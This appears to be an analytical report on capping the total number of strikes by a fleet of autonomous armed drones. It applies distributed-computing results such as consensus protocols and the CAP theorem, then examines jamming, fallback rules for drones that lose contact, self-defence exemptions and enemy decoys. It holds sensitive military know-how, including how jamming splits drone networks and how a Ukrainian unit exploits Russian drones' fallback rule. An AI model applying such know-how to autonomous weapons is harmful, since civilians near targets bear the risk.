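The station could send the order to stop early, after the eighth strike, to leave room for four more. That works only if the drones can't make more than four strikes before the order takes effect. If all 40 fire in the same second, the fleet makes 40 strikes even if the station reacts to the first. Allowing each drone to fire only at its own fixed time in each minute, with the times 1.5 seconds apart, would guarantee the limit without any messages, because at most four drones could fire in the six seconds after the eighth strike.

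Any scheme that relies on a stop order is dangerous when the radio fails, because a drone that misses the order keeps striking. If a drone must instead receive a message granting it the right to strike, it does not strike when that message is lost.

### The countdown problem

In the countdown problem, several observers each see some of the events, and a coordinator has to raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Computer scientists have worked out how few messages this takes. Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi point out in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* that an exact running total requires a message for every event. They therefore let the coordinator raise the alarm early, at any point in the last small fraction (ε) of the count before the threshold.

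Their method works in rounds. Suppose 40 sensors watch for a total of 12,800 events. At first, each sensor sends a short message for every 160 events it sees. After 40 messages, the confirmed total is 6,400. The true total is still below 12,800, because each sensor has fewer than 160 unreported events. The coordinator then tells the sensors to report every 80 events, and another 40 messages bring the confirmed total to 9,600. After six rounds, with batches of 160, 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5, the confirmed total is 12,600 and the coordinator raises the alarm. The sensors have sent 240 messages instead of 12,800.

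The number of messages grows in proportion to k log(1/ε), where k is the number of sensors and ε is the permitted error. Doubling the number of sensors doubles the messages, but halving the permitted error adds only one more round of 40. Another method from Cormode and colleagues removes the dependence on the number of sensors by having each one send a signal for only a random selection of its batches. The message count then depends on the accuracy and on the acceptable chance of a wrong answer, and halving the error quadruples the number of messages.

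Batching reports saves no messages with a budget of 12. The first batch size would be 12 ÷ 80, or 0.15 of a strike, so every drone has to report every strike. If the drones waited for their second strike before reporting, all 40 could strike once without sending a message. Cormode and colleagues say that for small thresholds each observer should sometimes report every event. Cormode (2013) explains in *The continuous distributed monitoring model*, a survey of the field, that research on these problems assumes that gathering all the observations in one place takes too much communication. Twelve short messages an hour use almost no bandwidth, so for a small strike budget the delay of each message matters far more than the number of messages.

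The best recent method for keeping a running estimate, rather than raising a single alarm, leads to the same conclusion. In *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting* (Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer, 2025), the coordinator starts each round with an exact count, n. Each observer then reports each new event with a probability of about √k ÷ (εn), where k is the number of observers and ε is the allowed relative error. For large counts, this reduces the number of messages by a factor of about √k, or roughly six for 40 observers. But distinguishing 12 strikes from 13 requires an error below about 8%, and the formula then gives about seven. Since a probability can't exceed one, the drones again report every strike.

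Cohen and colleagues also found that an older randomised method by Huang, Yi and Zhang can fail if the events depend on the displayed total. For example, one observer might receive all the events until the total changes, then the next observer might, and so on. Each observer stops just after a report, when the coordinator's estimate of its count is too high, and these errors add up. A planner that switched drones whenever the displayed total changed could cause this by accident. The new protocol avoids this because an event has the same effect on the estimate whichever observer sees it.

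### What the impossibility results rule out

To share rights in flight without exceeding the fleet's limit, the drones have to agree on who gets the remaining rights. Several well-known proofs show that machines can't always reach agreement over an unreliable network, but each proof depends on particular assumptions, and most don't rule out a strict budget.

The oldest such problem is the two generals problem, also called the coordinated attack problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) traces it to a 1978 work by Gray. Two generals camp on separate hills and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without confirmation that the message arrived. General B confirms, but won't attack without evidence that the confirmation arrived,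 and so on.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee that both generals attack together. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. It must be at least one, because with no messages B would not know the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without finding out whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it doesn't. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a smaller number would have been enough, which is a contradiction. The argument holds even if every messenger gets through.

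The proof assumes that any message can be lost. It rules out a guarantee that both sides attack at the same time or neither does, but it doesn't rule out a very high chance of success. Over an unreliable radio link, a commander can't guarantee that two drones will destroy either both of two radars or neither. A budget is easier to keep, because losing the message that transfers rights doesn't push the total over the limit.

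*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, shows that no protocol can guarantee a decision if a single machine might stop, even when every message arrives exactly once. The proof assumes that messages can take a very long time to arrive and that the machines have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use time limits to tell a dead machine from a slow one.

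Suppose the drones vote on whether drone 5 or drone 9 gets the last right. We can line up possible sets of votes so that each differs from the next by one drone's vote, starting with a set that leads to drone 5 and ending with one that leads to drone 9. Somewhere in the line, two neighbouring sets lead to different results. If the drone whose vote differs stops before sending anything, the others have the same information in both cases and must reach the same result. So for at least one of these two sets, the votes alone do not settle the result.

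The rest of the proof shows that there is always some order of events in which the longest-waiting message arrives and both results are still possible. Repeating this step gives a run in which every message arrives but the drones never decide.

In this run, the drones wait forever and never both receive the right, so the budget still holds. Fischer and colleagues also say their result doesn't make agreement impossible in practice. It shows that designers need realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability one. Real drones have clocks and can stop waiting for a silent member.

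The CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance, is the result that applies most directly to a fleet with broken links. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. If a network can lose messages, a service can't guarantee both that its answers are correct and that every request gets one.

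Gilbert and Lynch's later article, *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, gives a short proof that also applies to drones. Suppose drone 7 is cut off from the other 39, and the last total it received was 11. The others may or may not have made the twelfth strike since then. Drone 7 has received the same messages in both cases, so its software has to respond the same way. If it allows a strike, the fleet may make 13. If it waits for an update, it may wait forever. Refusing keeps the fleet within its limit but may leave the twelfth strike unused.

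The theorem concerns a simple shared memory in which every reading must return the latest value. This is an easier task than the vote in Fischer and colleagues' proof, but the network is worse because it loses messages. The theorem still allows the fleet to share a count while its links work, and it allows a cut-off drone to use a right it already holds, since using that right doesn't depend on what the other drones have done.

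A fleet with a large budget can also work from a slightly outdated count until the budget runs low. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of an airline that can sell seats this way while most of the plane is empty, but needs more accurate data as it fills. A fleet of 40 drones with a budget of 12 is like a nearly full plane from the start, because the drones could use the whole budget between two updates.

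### Majority agreement among the drones

Practical systems are usually designed to wait when they can't reach agreement. In Paxos and Raft, the best-known agreement protocols, a group of machines makes a decision once a majority of them have recorded it. Slow networks don't lead to conflicting decisions, but the group stops making decisions when no majority can communicate.

For a fleet of 40, the quorum is 21. In normal operation, one drone acts as leader, and assigning a right takes four steps:

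1. Drone 27 finds a target and sends the leader a request.
2. The leader checks that a right is left and sends the other 39 drones a proposal to assign it to drone 27.
3. Each drone saves the proposal and replies.
4. After 20 replies, which make 21 with the leader's own record, the decision counts and the leader sends drone 27 its right.

Any two groups of 21 drones out of 40 have at least two members in common. If the leader fails, its replacement needs support from 21 drones, at least two of which have a record of the last decision. The new leader therefore can't unknowingly assign the same right again. If the fleet splits into groups of 21 and 19, only the larger group can continue assigning rights, and if it splits evenly, neither group can.

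Each decision takes up to 80 messages: one request, 39 proposals, 39 replies and one grant. Twelve decisions take up to 960 messages, compared with 12 reports for noticing. On a mesh where messages need up to four hops, a single decision could take up to 320 transmissions, although one broadcast can reach several neighbours at once.

There don't seem to be any published measurements of how long this takes over several hops in a strike fleet, but measurements of single links allow a rough estimate. In flight tests for *AirSwarm* (2025), the Wi-Fi link to a small drone hovering ten metres away had an average delay of 26 milliseconds and a maximum of 66. If the request, proposal, reply and grant each need four hops, a decision takes 16 consecutive hops, or about 0.4 seconds at the average delay and 1.1 seconds at the maximum. With a radio that needed half a second per hop, it would take eight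 seconds.

Even eight seconds is short for a drone that requests the right as it sets out on an eight-minute flight to its target, but it is too long for one that spots a truck five seconds before the truck disappears under trees. The Wi-Fi figures are optimistic, because the test had no obstructions and the drone didn't compete with 39 others for the same channel.

Lost messages can add much more delay. Suppose each hop independently loses 5% of messages and the radios don't resend them. A proposal and its reply take eight hops, so each reply has a 66% chance of reaching the leader. The leader gets the 20 replies it needs in about 98% of attempts. If each hop loses 10%, the chance of each reply arriving falls to 43%, and only about one attempt in five succeeds.

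The leader can try again, but this takes more time. *Distributed Consensus Network* (2025) describes a test of Raft with the delay of each link set at 0.1 seconds, about the same as four of the Wi-Fi hops above. One attempt took about 0.2 seconds, and the leader tried again if it hadn't received enough replies after 0.3 seconds. If only one attempt in five succeeded, these retries would add more than a second on average.

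Shortcuts designed for good networks can add delay on poor ones. Fast Raft is a variant of Raft that tries a quicker procedure first and falls back on the usual one if that fails. *Implementation and Evaluation of Fast Raft for Hierarchical Consensus* (2025) found in tests on cloud servers that Fast Raft was slightly quicker when few packets were lost, but its delay increased once losses passed 4%, because the failed shortcuts added work. Such losses would be unusual in a data centre, but wireless networks, as Gilbert and Lynch note, often lose messages unpredictably.

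Crashes during the vote also add time. According to Gilbert and Lynch, guaranteed agreement requires that fewer than half of the members crash, and it can take f + 2 rounds of timely messages if up to f members may crash. The example fleet can therefore tolerate at most 19 crashes and may need up to 21 rounds. Those rounds would take about two seconds at 0.1 seconds per round, or 42 seconds at half a second per hop and four hops per round.

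Heavy losses pose a more basic problem, because if only 12 of the 40 drones get through, they can't form a quorum of 21. The fleet could vote to remove lost drones from its membership while at least 21 still work, but an air defence may destroy too many in the first minute for that vote to pass.

A smaller voting group of five well-placed machines, such as high-flying relays and ground stations, could maintain the count for all 40 drones with a quorum of three. The leader would need only two replies from the other four, and each vote would take eight messages instead of 78. With 10% losses per hop, an attempt would succeed about 58% of the time instead of about 20%. But with 5% losses, the small group would succeed 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the large one. It would also stop working if any three of its machines were lost. Google's Chubby service, which uses Paxos to coordinate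 other software, avoids most of these difficulties because a group's servers usually share one data centre, where links are fast and failures are rare.

Drone researchers have started to adopt majority agreement, but for purposes other than counting strikes. *SwarmRaft* (2025) proposes it for coordinating swarms when satellite navigation is degraded.

### Why a limited stock needs coordination

A cleverer data structure can't remove the need for coordination. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives an exact test for when copies of a database can accept changes without communicating. They can do so if merging any two valid states they could reach separately from the same starting point always gives another valid state. Otherwise, they have to coordinate.

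Groups of drones that lose contact can exceed a shared strike budget. If the limit is 12 and two groups separate after 11 strikes, each can make what it counts as the twelfth, for a combined total of 13. Bailis and colleagues show more generally that increases to a counter with an upper limit require coordination, while decreases don't. A list of targets that the fleet has hit doesn't require coordination either, because two lists can always be combined. The drones can therefore share information about damage whenever their links allow, without waiting for agreement.

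In Bailis and colleagues' measurements, coordination was a problem mainly because of the volume of requests. If each decision takes d seconds and has to finish before the next begins, the system can make at most 1/d decisions a second. Between data centres in Virginia and Oregon, each decision took 83 milliseconds, which allowed only about 12 a second. That would severely limit a large website but not a fleet that needs 12 decisions an hour. Even at eight seconds each, the leader could assign all 12 rights in 96 seconds. The serious problem for a strike fleet is that a drone can't get a right when the links are down.

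Dividing the stock in advance moves the coordination to a time when the links work. Bailis and colleagues give the example of a $100 bank balance divided among five servers, each of which can pay out $20 without contacting the others. When the commander assigns 12 rights before launch, the drones coordinate on the ground, over cables if necessary, so no target escapes while they wait for replies.

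This is consistent with the theorem, which also assumes that each copy must accept any change that looks valid from its own data. Dividing the budget drops that requirement, because a drone without a right must refuse a strike even if its latest data show that the fleet has made only three.

A commander could also combine the two methods, for instance by assigning eight rights before launch and leaving four for majority agreement in flight. A drone that lost contact could still use a right it already held, while connected drones could compete for the other four. If the fleet lost its quorum, those four would go unused, but the total could not exceed 12.

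## What jamming does to a shared budget

Radio jamming can stop a fleet's drones from exchanging messages with one another and with their operators. Under the same jamming, the example fleet might be unable to strike at all, keep to 12 strikes or make 40, depending on how it shares its budget.

### How jamming breaks links

A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies as a signal until the receiver can no longer separate the two and recover the message. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer who compares a drone's signal to a song. He says the simplest way to drown out the words is to play something else through a bigger speaker. If the listener can still pick out a fast rapper, the officer plays a second rapper at the same speed.

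Whether a message gets through jamming depends on how strong the signal and the noise are at the receiver. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance. Suppose drone 5 is three kilometres from drone 6, and a jammer as powerful as their radios is one kilometre beyond drone 5. At drone 5, the noise is nine times as strong as the signal from drone 6. At drone 6, four kilometres from the jammer, the signal from drone 5 is almost twice as strong as the noise. Drone 6 may therefore receive messages from drone 5 while drone 5 receives nothing.

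One-way links like this complicate a shared budget. Drone 5 can report its strikes, but it can't receive a strike right or confirmation that its reports arrived. FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, have a similar weakness. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with the control signal has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet, but that the video link back to the pilot remains acutely vulnerable.

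*A Jamming-resilient Algorithm for Self-triggered Network Coordination* (Senejohnny, Tesi and De Persis, 2016) describes reactive jamming, in which the jammer sends a burst of noise only when it detects a message. The burst can be short because one wrong bit can spoil the whole message. Constant noise can also keep radios from transmitting at all if they wait for a clear channel first.

When jamming blocks every route between two parts of a fleet, it partitions the fleet into groups that can't exchange messages. A mesh with many routes is harder to partition than a fleet that depends on one relay.

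Jammers can also block satellite navigation, which many drones use to set their clocks. Losing it matters little for strike leases, because quartz clocks drift so slowly. It matters more for radios that avoid jamming by switching frequency on a shared schedule. If they switch 100 times a second, a clock that drifts 0.07 seconds in an hour ends up seven steps off, so the radios have to correct one another's timing while they still have contact. False satellite signals are more dangerous than missing ones because they could set a clock back and so extend a lease. The release controller should ignore any time signal that would do this.

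### Jamming in Ukraine and the responses to it

There seem to be no public figures on how often jamming splits a group of cooperating drones. Reports from Ukraine mostly describe single drones that lose navigation or contact with an operator. Earlier in the war, Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* cited a finding by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group, that 45% of Russian drones were “lost” to electronic warfare over two months.

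Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports Ukrainian military data on GMLRS, a US-designed guided rocket. Nearly 70% of the rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025. Jamming explains only part of the decline, because Russia also learned to shoot down more of them.

Drone makers have responded partly by using more frequencies. According to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, FPV drones mainly used two bands in 2023, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side's jammers covered the whole range along the front.

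Mesh radios are another way around jamming. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Russian strike on a Kyiv business centre that went ahead despite jamming systems across the city. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, a second drone circled nearly three kilometres above the first and relayed its signals. Chains of such drones extend the link deep into Ukraine from ground stations near the front or the border. Russia turned to these radios after SpaceX blocked its unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026.

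A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable back to its operator instead of using radio. Beskrestnov first documented Russian ones in March 2024. According to Molloy, their typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres by January 2026, and later reports put it at 40 to 50 kilometres. The spool's weight reduces the payload, and the cable can snag on trees. Even so, Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%.

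Cables could also keep a strike count working under jamming. Each cable connects a drone only to its operator, but the operators' stations could share one counter over wired links on the ground. A radio jammer couldn't interrupt these connections, though a drone whose cable snapped would still be cut off.

Other drones need less contact because they carry more of their guidance on board. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes drones that compare the ground below with stored pictures, which reduces their dependence on satellites. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that people still flew smaller drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch to the target.

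The gains from onboard guidance appear to be large, though estimates differ. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. War Room, a US Army War College site, reports that FPV accuracy improved from 30–50% to around 80%. Neither figure isolates the effect of jamming, and CSIS also credits the software with making up for unskilled pilots.

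### Jamming encourages autonomy

Jamming gives militaries a strong reason to build drones that can attack without a link, and it also interrupts the shared count. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports Beskrestnov's account of this problem in Kyiv in December 2026. One system of jammers blocked satellite navigation over the city and another blocked radio control, but Shahed attack drones that guided themselves still got through and, in his words, hit the city practically "at random". The attack on December 2 killed at least nine people.

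There is no sign that those drones had a strike budget. But if a fleet with a strike budget had used the same kind of guidance, jamming its radios would have left the drones able to attack but unable to find out how many others had attacked.

The conflict is mild if the drone guides itself only at the end of its flight. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts that stretch at the final 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes between 6 seconds and a minute at 60 kilometres an hour. The drone can get permission to strike before it loses contact, and the counter can treat that permission as used until someone confirms what happened. Jamming in the last minute may then hide the result of the strike, but it doesn't lead to an uncounted strike.

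The conflict is much more severe for drones that search for targets on their own for an hour. They may find their first target long after their last message, so each drone needs either the right to act before it loses contact or a rule for acting without that right.

### Reaching agreement over links that keep failing

Jamming is often intermittent, and control engineers have worked out how much of it some systems can withstand. De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, studied a machine that may go off course unless a controller keeps sending corrections. The jammer can choose its moments freely, but by any time t it may have blocked the link for no longer than

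κ + t/τ

Here 1/τ is the share of time for which it can jam in the long run, and κ allows for a longer spell at the start. De Persis and Tesi proved that the machine stays under control if this share is small enough. When corrections are very frequent while the link works, their condition is roughly

1/τ < λ ÷ (λ + ρ)

where λ is the rate at which errors shrink while corrections arrive and ρ is the rate at which they may grow during jamming. If errors grow as fast as they shrink, the jammer can block the link for almost half the time without destroying control. If errors grow three times as fast, it can block the link for almost a quarter of the time.

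Senejohnny and colleagues applied similar limits to a network whose members try to agree on a number. Each member starts with its own number and keeps moving it towards those of its neighbours. When a jammer blocks a link, the member ignores that neighbour for the moment and tries again after a fixed interval. The members are certain to reach approximate agreement if every link meets this condition:

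share of time blocked + (retry interval ÷ average time between bursts) < 1

The second term is needed because a reactive jammer can stop every message with bursts so short that they block the link for only a tiny fraction of the time.

Suppose a drone retries every second, and a jammer blocks its link for two seconds out of every four. The sum is 0.5 + 1/4, or 0.75, so some messages will get through. The formula of Senejohnny and colleagues guarantees that one will succeed within 12 seconds of a failure, even if the jammer varies its timing within the same limits. If the jammer blocks 2.8 seconds out of every four, the sum rises to 0.95 and the guaranteed maximum wait to about 57 seconds. If the sum is one or more, there is no guarantee. Ordinary message losses also add to the sum, so if jamming contributes 0.75, they must stay below 25%.

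Senejohnny and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of 40 members with four neighbours each. They jammed each link separately in a random pattern. Six sample links were down 45 to 59% of the time, and the members' numbers still converged. The simulation did not include aircraft or real radios.

A jammer can permanently block some links without preventing agreement, as long as the remaining links still connect everyone. But if it permanently blocks the only link between two groups, they can't agree. The later paper *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2016), which shares its main title with De Persis and Tesi's paper, similarly notes that the control problem can't be solved if jamming is unlimited. *Characterization of full-scale denial-of-service* (2023) finds that no update rule can maintain stability if communication is never possible.

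A mesh also doesn't help if one jammer covers the whole network. *Towards Stabilization of Distributed Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017) deals with machines on a shared network, where jamming interrupts every member's messages at once. Spreading a fleet over several frequencies or a wider area would make it harder to jam all at once.

These results help predict delays, but they don't solve the strike budget problem. With the simulation's settings, the proof guarantees only that the members' numbers, which start between 0 and 1, end up within 0.195 of one another. A fleet needs an exact count to tell the twelfth strike from the thirteenth. The members can also correct a wrong number later, but a drone can't take back a strike. If every strike requires a right, intermittent jamming makes drones wait longer for a right but doesn't cause overshoot.

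The closest flight test to this work seems to be a test of jammer avoidance. In July 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported that the US companies L3Harris and Shield AI had flown a drone that detected electronic threats and shared their positions over a network. Software then rerouted other drones around the threats without an operator. This could help a fleet stay connected, but the drones need working links to share the warning.

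### The example fleet in three groups

Suppose jamming splits the 40 drones into groups of 25, 10 and 5 before any of them strikes. Drones can exchange messages within their own group but not with other groups. The table gives the most strikes each group could make in the first hour, assuming plenty of targets. The last column covers a worse case, in which jamming isolates every drone from the start.

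| Design | Group of 25 | Group of 10 | Group of 5 | Fleet total | Total if every drone is isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-platform caps alone | 25 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Each group assumes the full budget is its own | 12 | 10 | 5 | 27 | 40 |
| Majority agreement | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 12 rights dealt at random | 7.5 on average | 3 on average | 1.5 on average | 12 | 12 |
| 8 rights dealt at random, 4 by majority agreement | 9 on average | 2 on average | 1 on average | 12 | 8 |
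| Three-tenths of a right per drone, pooled in each group | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 0 |

The 27 strikes happen because the software counts silent drones as not having struck. The group of 25 makes 12 strikes and stops. The two smaller groups never reach 12, so only the limit of one strike per drone restrains them. If the split lasted six hours, the fleet could make 162 strikes instead of the 72 the commander wanted.

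A later split does less harm under this design. If the group of 25 has already made eight strikes and every drone has received that total, each group assumes four are left. Together they can make 12 more, for a total of 20. Once the links return, the groups can add up their strikes, but by then any overshoot has already happened.

Under majority agreement, only the group of 25 meets the quorum of 21, so the group of 5 can't strike even if all the targets are in front of it. A central counter at a ground station has a similar weakness, since only the group in contact with the station can get rights.

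Dealing the 12 rights to randomly chosen drones before launch gives each group a share that it can move among its members, but the shares vary a good deal. The group of 5 holds no rights about 15% of the time and three or more about as often, while the group of 10 holds none about 1.5% of the time. Keeping four rights back for majority agreement gives the largest group more flexibility, but it raises the group of 5's chance of having none to about 31%.

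A commander who expects certain drones to stay together can do better than chance. If the fleet flies as eight squads of five, the commander could give two rights to each of four squads and one to each of the others, so that every squad that stayed together would have at least one. This works only if jamming splits the fleet along squad lines, and an enemy's jammers may divide it differently.

Issuing fractions of a right could remove that dependence. The fleet's software could issue 120 tenths of a right, three to each drone, and require ten for a strike. Any four drones in contact would have 12 tenths, enough for one strike, and the 120 tenths would limit the whole fleet to 12 strikes. In the three-way split, the leftover tenths in the groups of 25 and 5 would add up to one unused right. An isolated drone could never strike, however, so complete jamming would reduce the total to zero. Whole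 rights are better if the commander expects drones to lose contact one by one, and fractions are better if the drones will probably stay in small groups.

### Rules for a drone that loses contact

The commander also has to decide what a drone should do when it can't reach the rest of the fleet. Control engineers face a simpler version of this choice. *Finite-Time Stability Under Denial of Service* (2020) describes how a jammed machine can either keep following its last command or apply no command. The choice has far more serious consequences for a drone, because its last command might be an order to attack.

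The most cautious rule is for an isolated drone to stop striking. This keeps it from adding to the total but leaves any rights it holds unused. Alternatively, the drone can use the rights it already holds and then stop. If each of 12 drones holds one right when jamming isolates the whole fleet, the total is still at most 12.

A third rule would let each isolated drone revert to its own cap of one strike an hour, which allows 40 strikes. A commander might defend this as a deterrent, because an enemy who jams the fleet would face more strikes. But civilians near the targets would bear some of the extra risk, and the drones could lose contact for reasons other than enemy jamming. In October 2026, for example, speed restrictions affected Ukraine's military Starlink terminals. *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports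 that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet drones fell from 77% to about 74% around that time. The decline was small, and the restrictions may not have caused all of it. Still, if a satellite company's decision cut off contact with the drones, this rule could raise the number of permitted strikes from 12 to 40.

A drone that reverts to its own cap also has to decide when it has lost contact. If it waits for ten seconds of silence, it could switch to the looser limit while still part of the network, because a working link might stay silent for up to 12 seconds under the intermittent jamming described above. A longer wait would reduce such mistakes but wouldn't prevent them during longer jamming. A drone that may strike only when it holds a right to do so doesn't need to make this judgement, because the same rule applies with or without contact.

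The main objection to any rule that makes drones stop is that it invites jamming. If the enemy can disarm 40 drones by switching on a transmitter, it has little reason to fire missiles at them. Laichter and Moroziuk describe how a Ukrainian unit exploits a fallback rule in some Russian drones, which turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit jams a drone until it turns back, stops jamming so that it comes forward, and then jams it again. The drone circles until its fuel runs out.

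Issuing rights before launch answers much of this objection. Jamming can't create extra rights or remove those a drone already holds, so the enemy can't be sure that any particular drone is harmless. But short leases would weaken this protection. If each right lapses after ten minutes unless the ground station renews it, the enemy can disarm the fleet by jamming for slightly longer than that. A commander who expects jamming should issue rights that last for as long as the drones may need them, and accept that the station will recover unused rights later.

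The fleet could also use some of its budget against the jammer. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a single drone to destroy the electronic warfare station before the rest followed. A fibre-optic drone would suit this task because the jammer can't break its link. The attack would use one of the example fleet's 12 rights.

Even with these measures, jamming can prevent strikes that the budget allows. If every drone is isolated and 12 of the 40 hold a right at random, a drone that finds a target has a 30% chance of being able to strike it. Ten drones that each find a target would make three strikes on average. With working links, they could collect rights from the others and hit all ten. The commander could issue 20 rights instead, which would raise the average to five strikes but also raise the fleet's maximum from 12 to 20. A commander who needs all ten strikes under heavy jamming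 has to allow a higher total or find a more reliable link.

### The self-defence exemption

Some commanders would accept a stop rule only if isolated drones could still defend themselves or nearby troops. But an exemption without its own limit could make the budget ineffective, because the number of actions it allowed would depend on how the software defines self-defence.

Suppose the group of 5, with no rights left, flies past an enemy battery that has one radar and four missile launchers. One launcher fires at a drone. If self-defence means stopping a missile in flight, the exemption probably permits no strikes on the battery, and most strike drones couldn't hit the missile anyway. If self-defence includes destroying a launcher that has fired, the group can make one extra strike. If it covers anything that threatens the drones, the group can strike the radar and all four launchers, which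 is as many strikes as the drones' own caps would allow.

A strike drone over enemy territory is under threat for most of its flight, so the broadest definition hardly restricts it. If jamming counted as an attack, a drone that lost contact because of an enemy jammer would also be permitted to strike it, even if no one had fired.

The case for exempting self-defence is also weaker for drones than for people. A soldier who has to wait for permission may die, while a drone that waits may be destroyed, which would cost its owner some money. It would be odd to let a cheap drone save itself by exceeding a limit meant to protect people.

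The exemption is easier to justify when the drone is protecting people, for example by intercepting missiles or attack drones approaching a convoy. Stopping an incoming munition also usually endangers bystanders less than attacking its launch site, though falling wreckage can still hurt someone. A commander could exempt such interceptions from the budget and count every strike on a launcher, vehicle or person.

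That rule would still depend on the drone correctly recognising an incoming weapon. If the software mistook a passing civilian aircraft for an attack drone, the budget wouldn't limit how many times it repeated the mistake. To set a limit, the commander could give each of the 12 drones guarding a convoy a separate allowance of two interceptions, on top of the fleet's 12 strikes. The drones could then make at most 24 interceptions without new approval. If the enemy launched more weapons than that, the drones would have to leave the rest to other defences. For a crewed ship or a field hospital, a commander might reasonably decide that running out of interceptions is a worse risk than repeated mistakes, and set no limit.

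## How an adversary could exploit the coordination

Besides jamming, an enemy can exploit a shared budget by tricking the drones into wasting strikes, waiting until the budget runs out, or sending false messages about the strike count. Someone who wants a wider war might also try to make the fleet strike more often than its commander allowed. There seem to be no public reports of anyone using these methods against a fleet with a strike budget, so the evidence comes from decoys in Ukraine and from computer science.

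### Using up the budget with decoys

Suppose the example fleet finds 48 vehicles that look identical to its sensors, of which 12 are real and 36 are decoys. If every strike destroys its target and no two drones choose the same vehicle, 12 strikes destroy three real vehicles on average, and none about 2% of the time. With only the per-platform caps, the fleet can make 40 strikes, which destroy ten real vehicles on average.

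Those averages depend on the drones dividing the vehicles among themselves. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proved that spreading identical shots as evenly as possible over identical targets is the best strategy for a single salvo, even when there are fewer shots than targets. If the drones chose at random, 12 strikes would destroy about 2.7 real vehicles and 40 strikes only 6.8.

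The table gives the average number of real vehicles destroyed, out of 12, as the enemy adds decoys.

| Decoys | Shared budget of 12 | 40 separately capped strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 28 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 36 | 3 | 10 |
| 108 | 1.2 | 4 |

Under the separate caps, the first 28 decoys don't help the enemy, because the fleet has 28 strikes to spare. With a budget of 12, even the first decoy helps, although each one adds less than the one before. The budget does reduce the danger to bystanders. With 36 decoys, the fleet wastes nine strikes under the budget instead of 30 under the separate caps, and any wasted strike could hurt someone nearby.

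Three decoys for every real vehicle is a realistic ratio. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024), Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, imagined offering partners "a real HIMARS, three HIMARS dummies" and a manual. HIMARS is a truck-mounted American rocket launcher. Wooden copies drew at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Washington Post* (2022).

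Decoys are also cheap. Ukrainian volunteers eventually built dummy anti-tank missile launchers for about $26 each, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M* compares the Russian missile's price with that of a decoy worth up to $25,000. At these prices, 36 decoys would cost between about $940 and $900,000, depending on what they imitate.

Real decoys are probably less effective than the identical ones in the example. A person involved in making decoys told Ukrainska Pravda that, according to military experts, proper use can cut equipment losses by 30 to 50%. Three perfect decoys per vehicle would cut losses from a fixed number of strikes by 75%.

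Russia also uses flying decoys on a large scale. It launched 54,538 Shahed-type drones in 2025, about 59% of them strike drones and the rest decoys (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that decoys made up 35 to 40% of the drones in large attacks in 2026, and that Ukrainian air defences can't distinguish them from attack drones. A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed.

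A separate allowance for interceptions has the same weakness as a strike budget. If 12 drones guarding a convoy may make 24 interceptions in total, the enemy could use up the allowance by sending 24 Gerberas, which would cost $48,000 to $72,000, about the price of one Shahed.

### Defences against decoys

The most direct defence is to inspect targets more closely. Suppose the drones take a second look and identify 70% of the decoys, and also mistake 10% of the real vehicles for decoys. About 11 decoys and 11 real vehicles remain on the target list, so 12 strikes destroy an average of six real vehicles instead of three. But the drones spend longer near the enemy's defences, and about one real vehicle in ten escapes.

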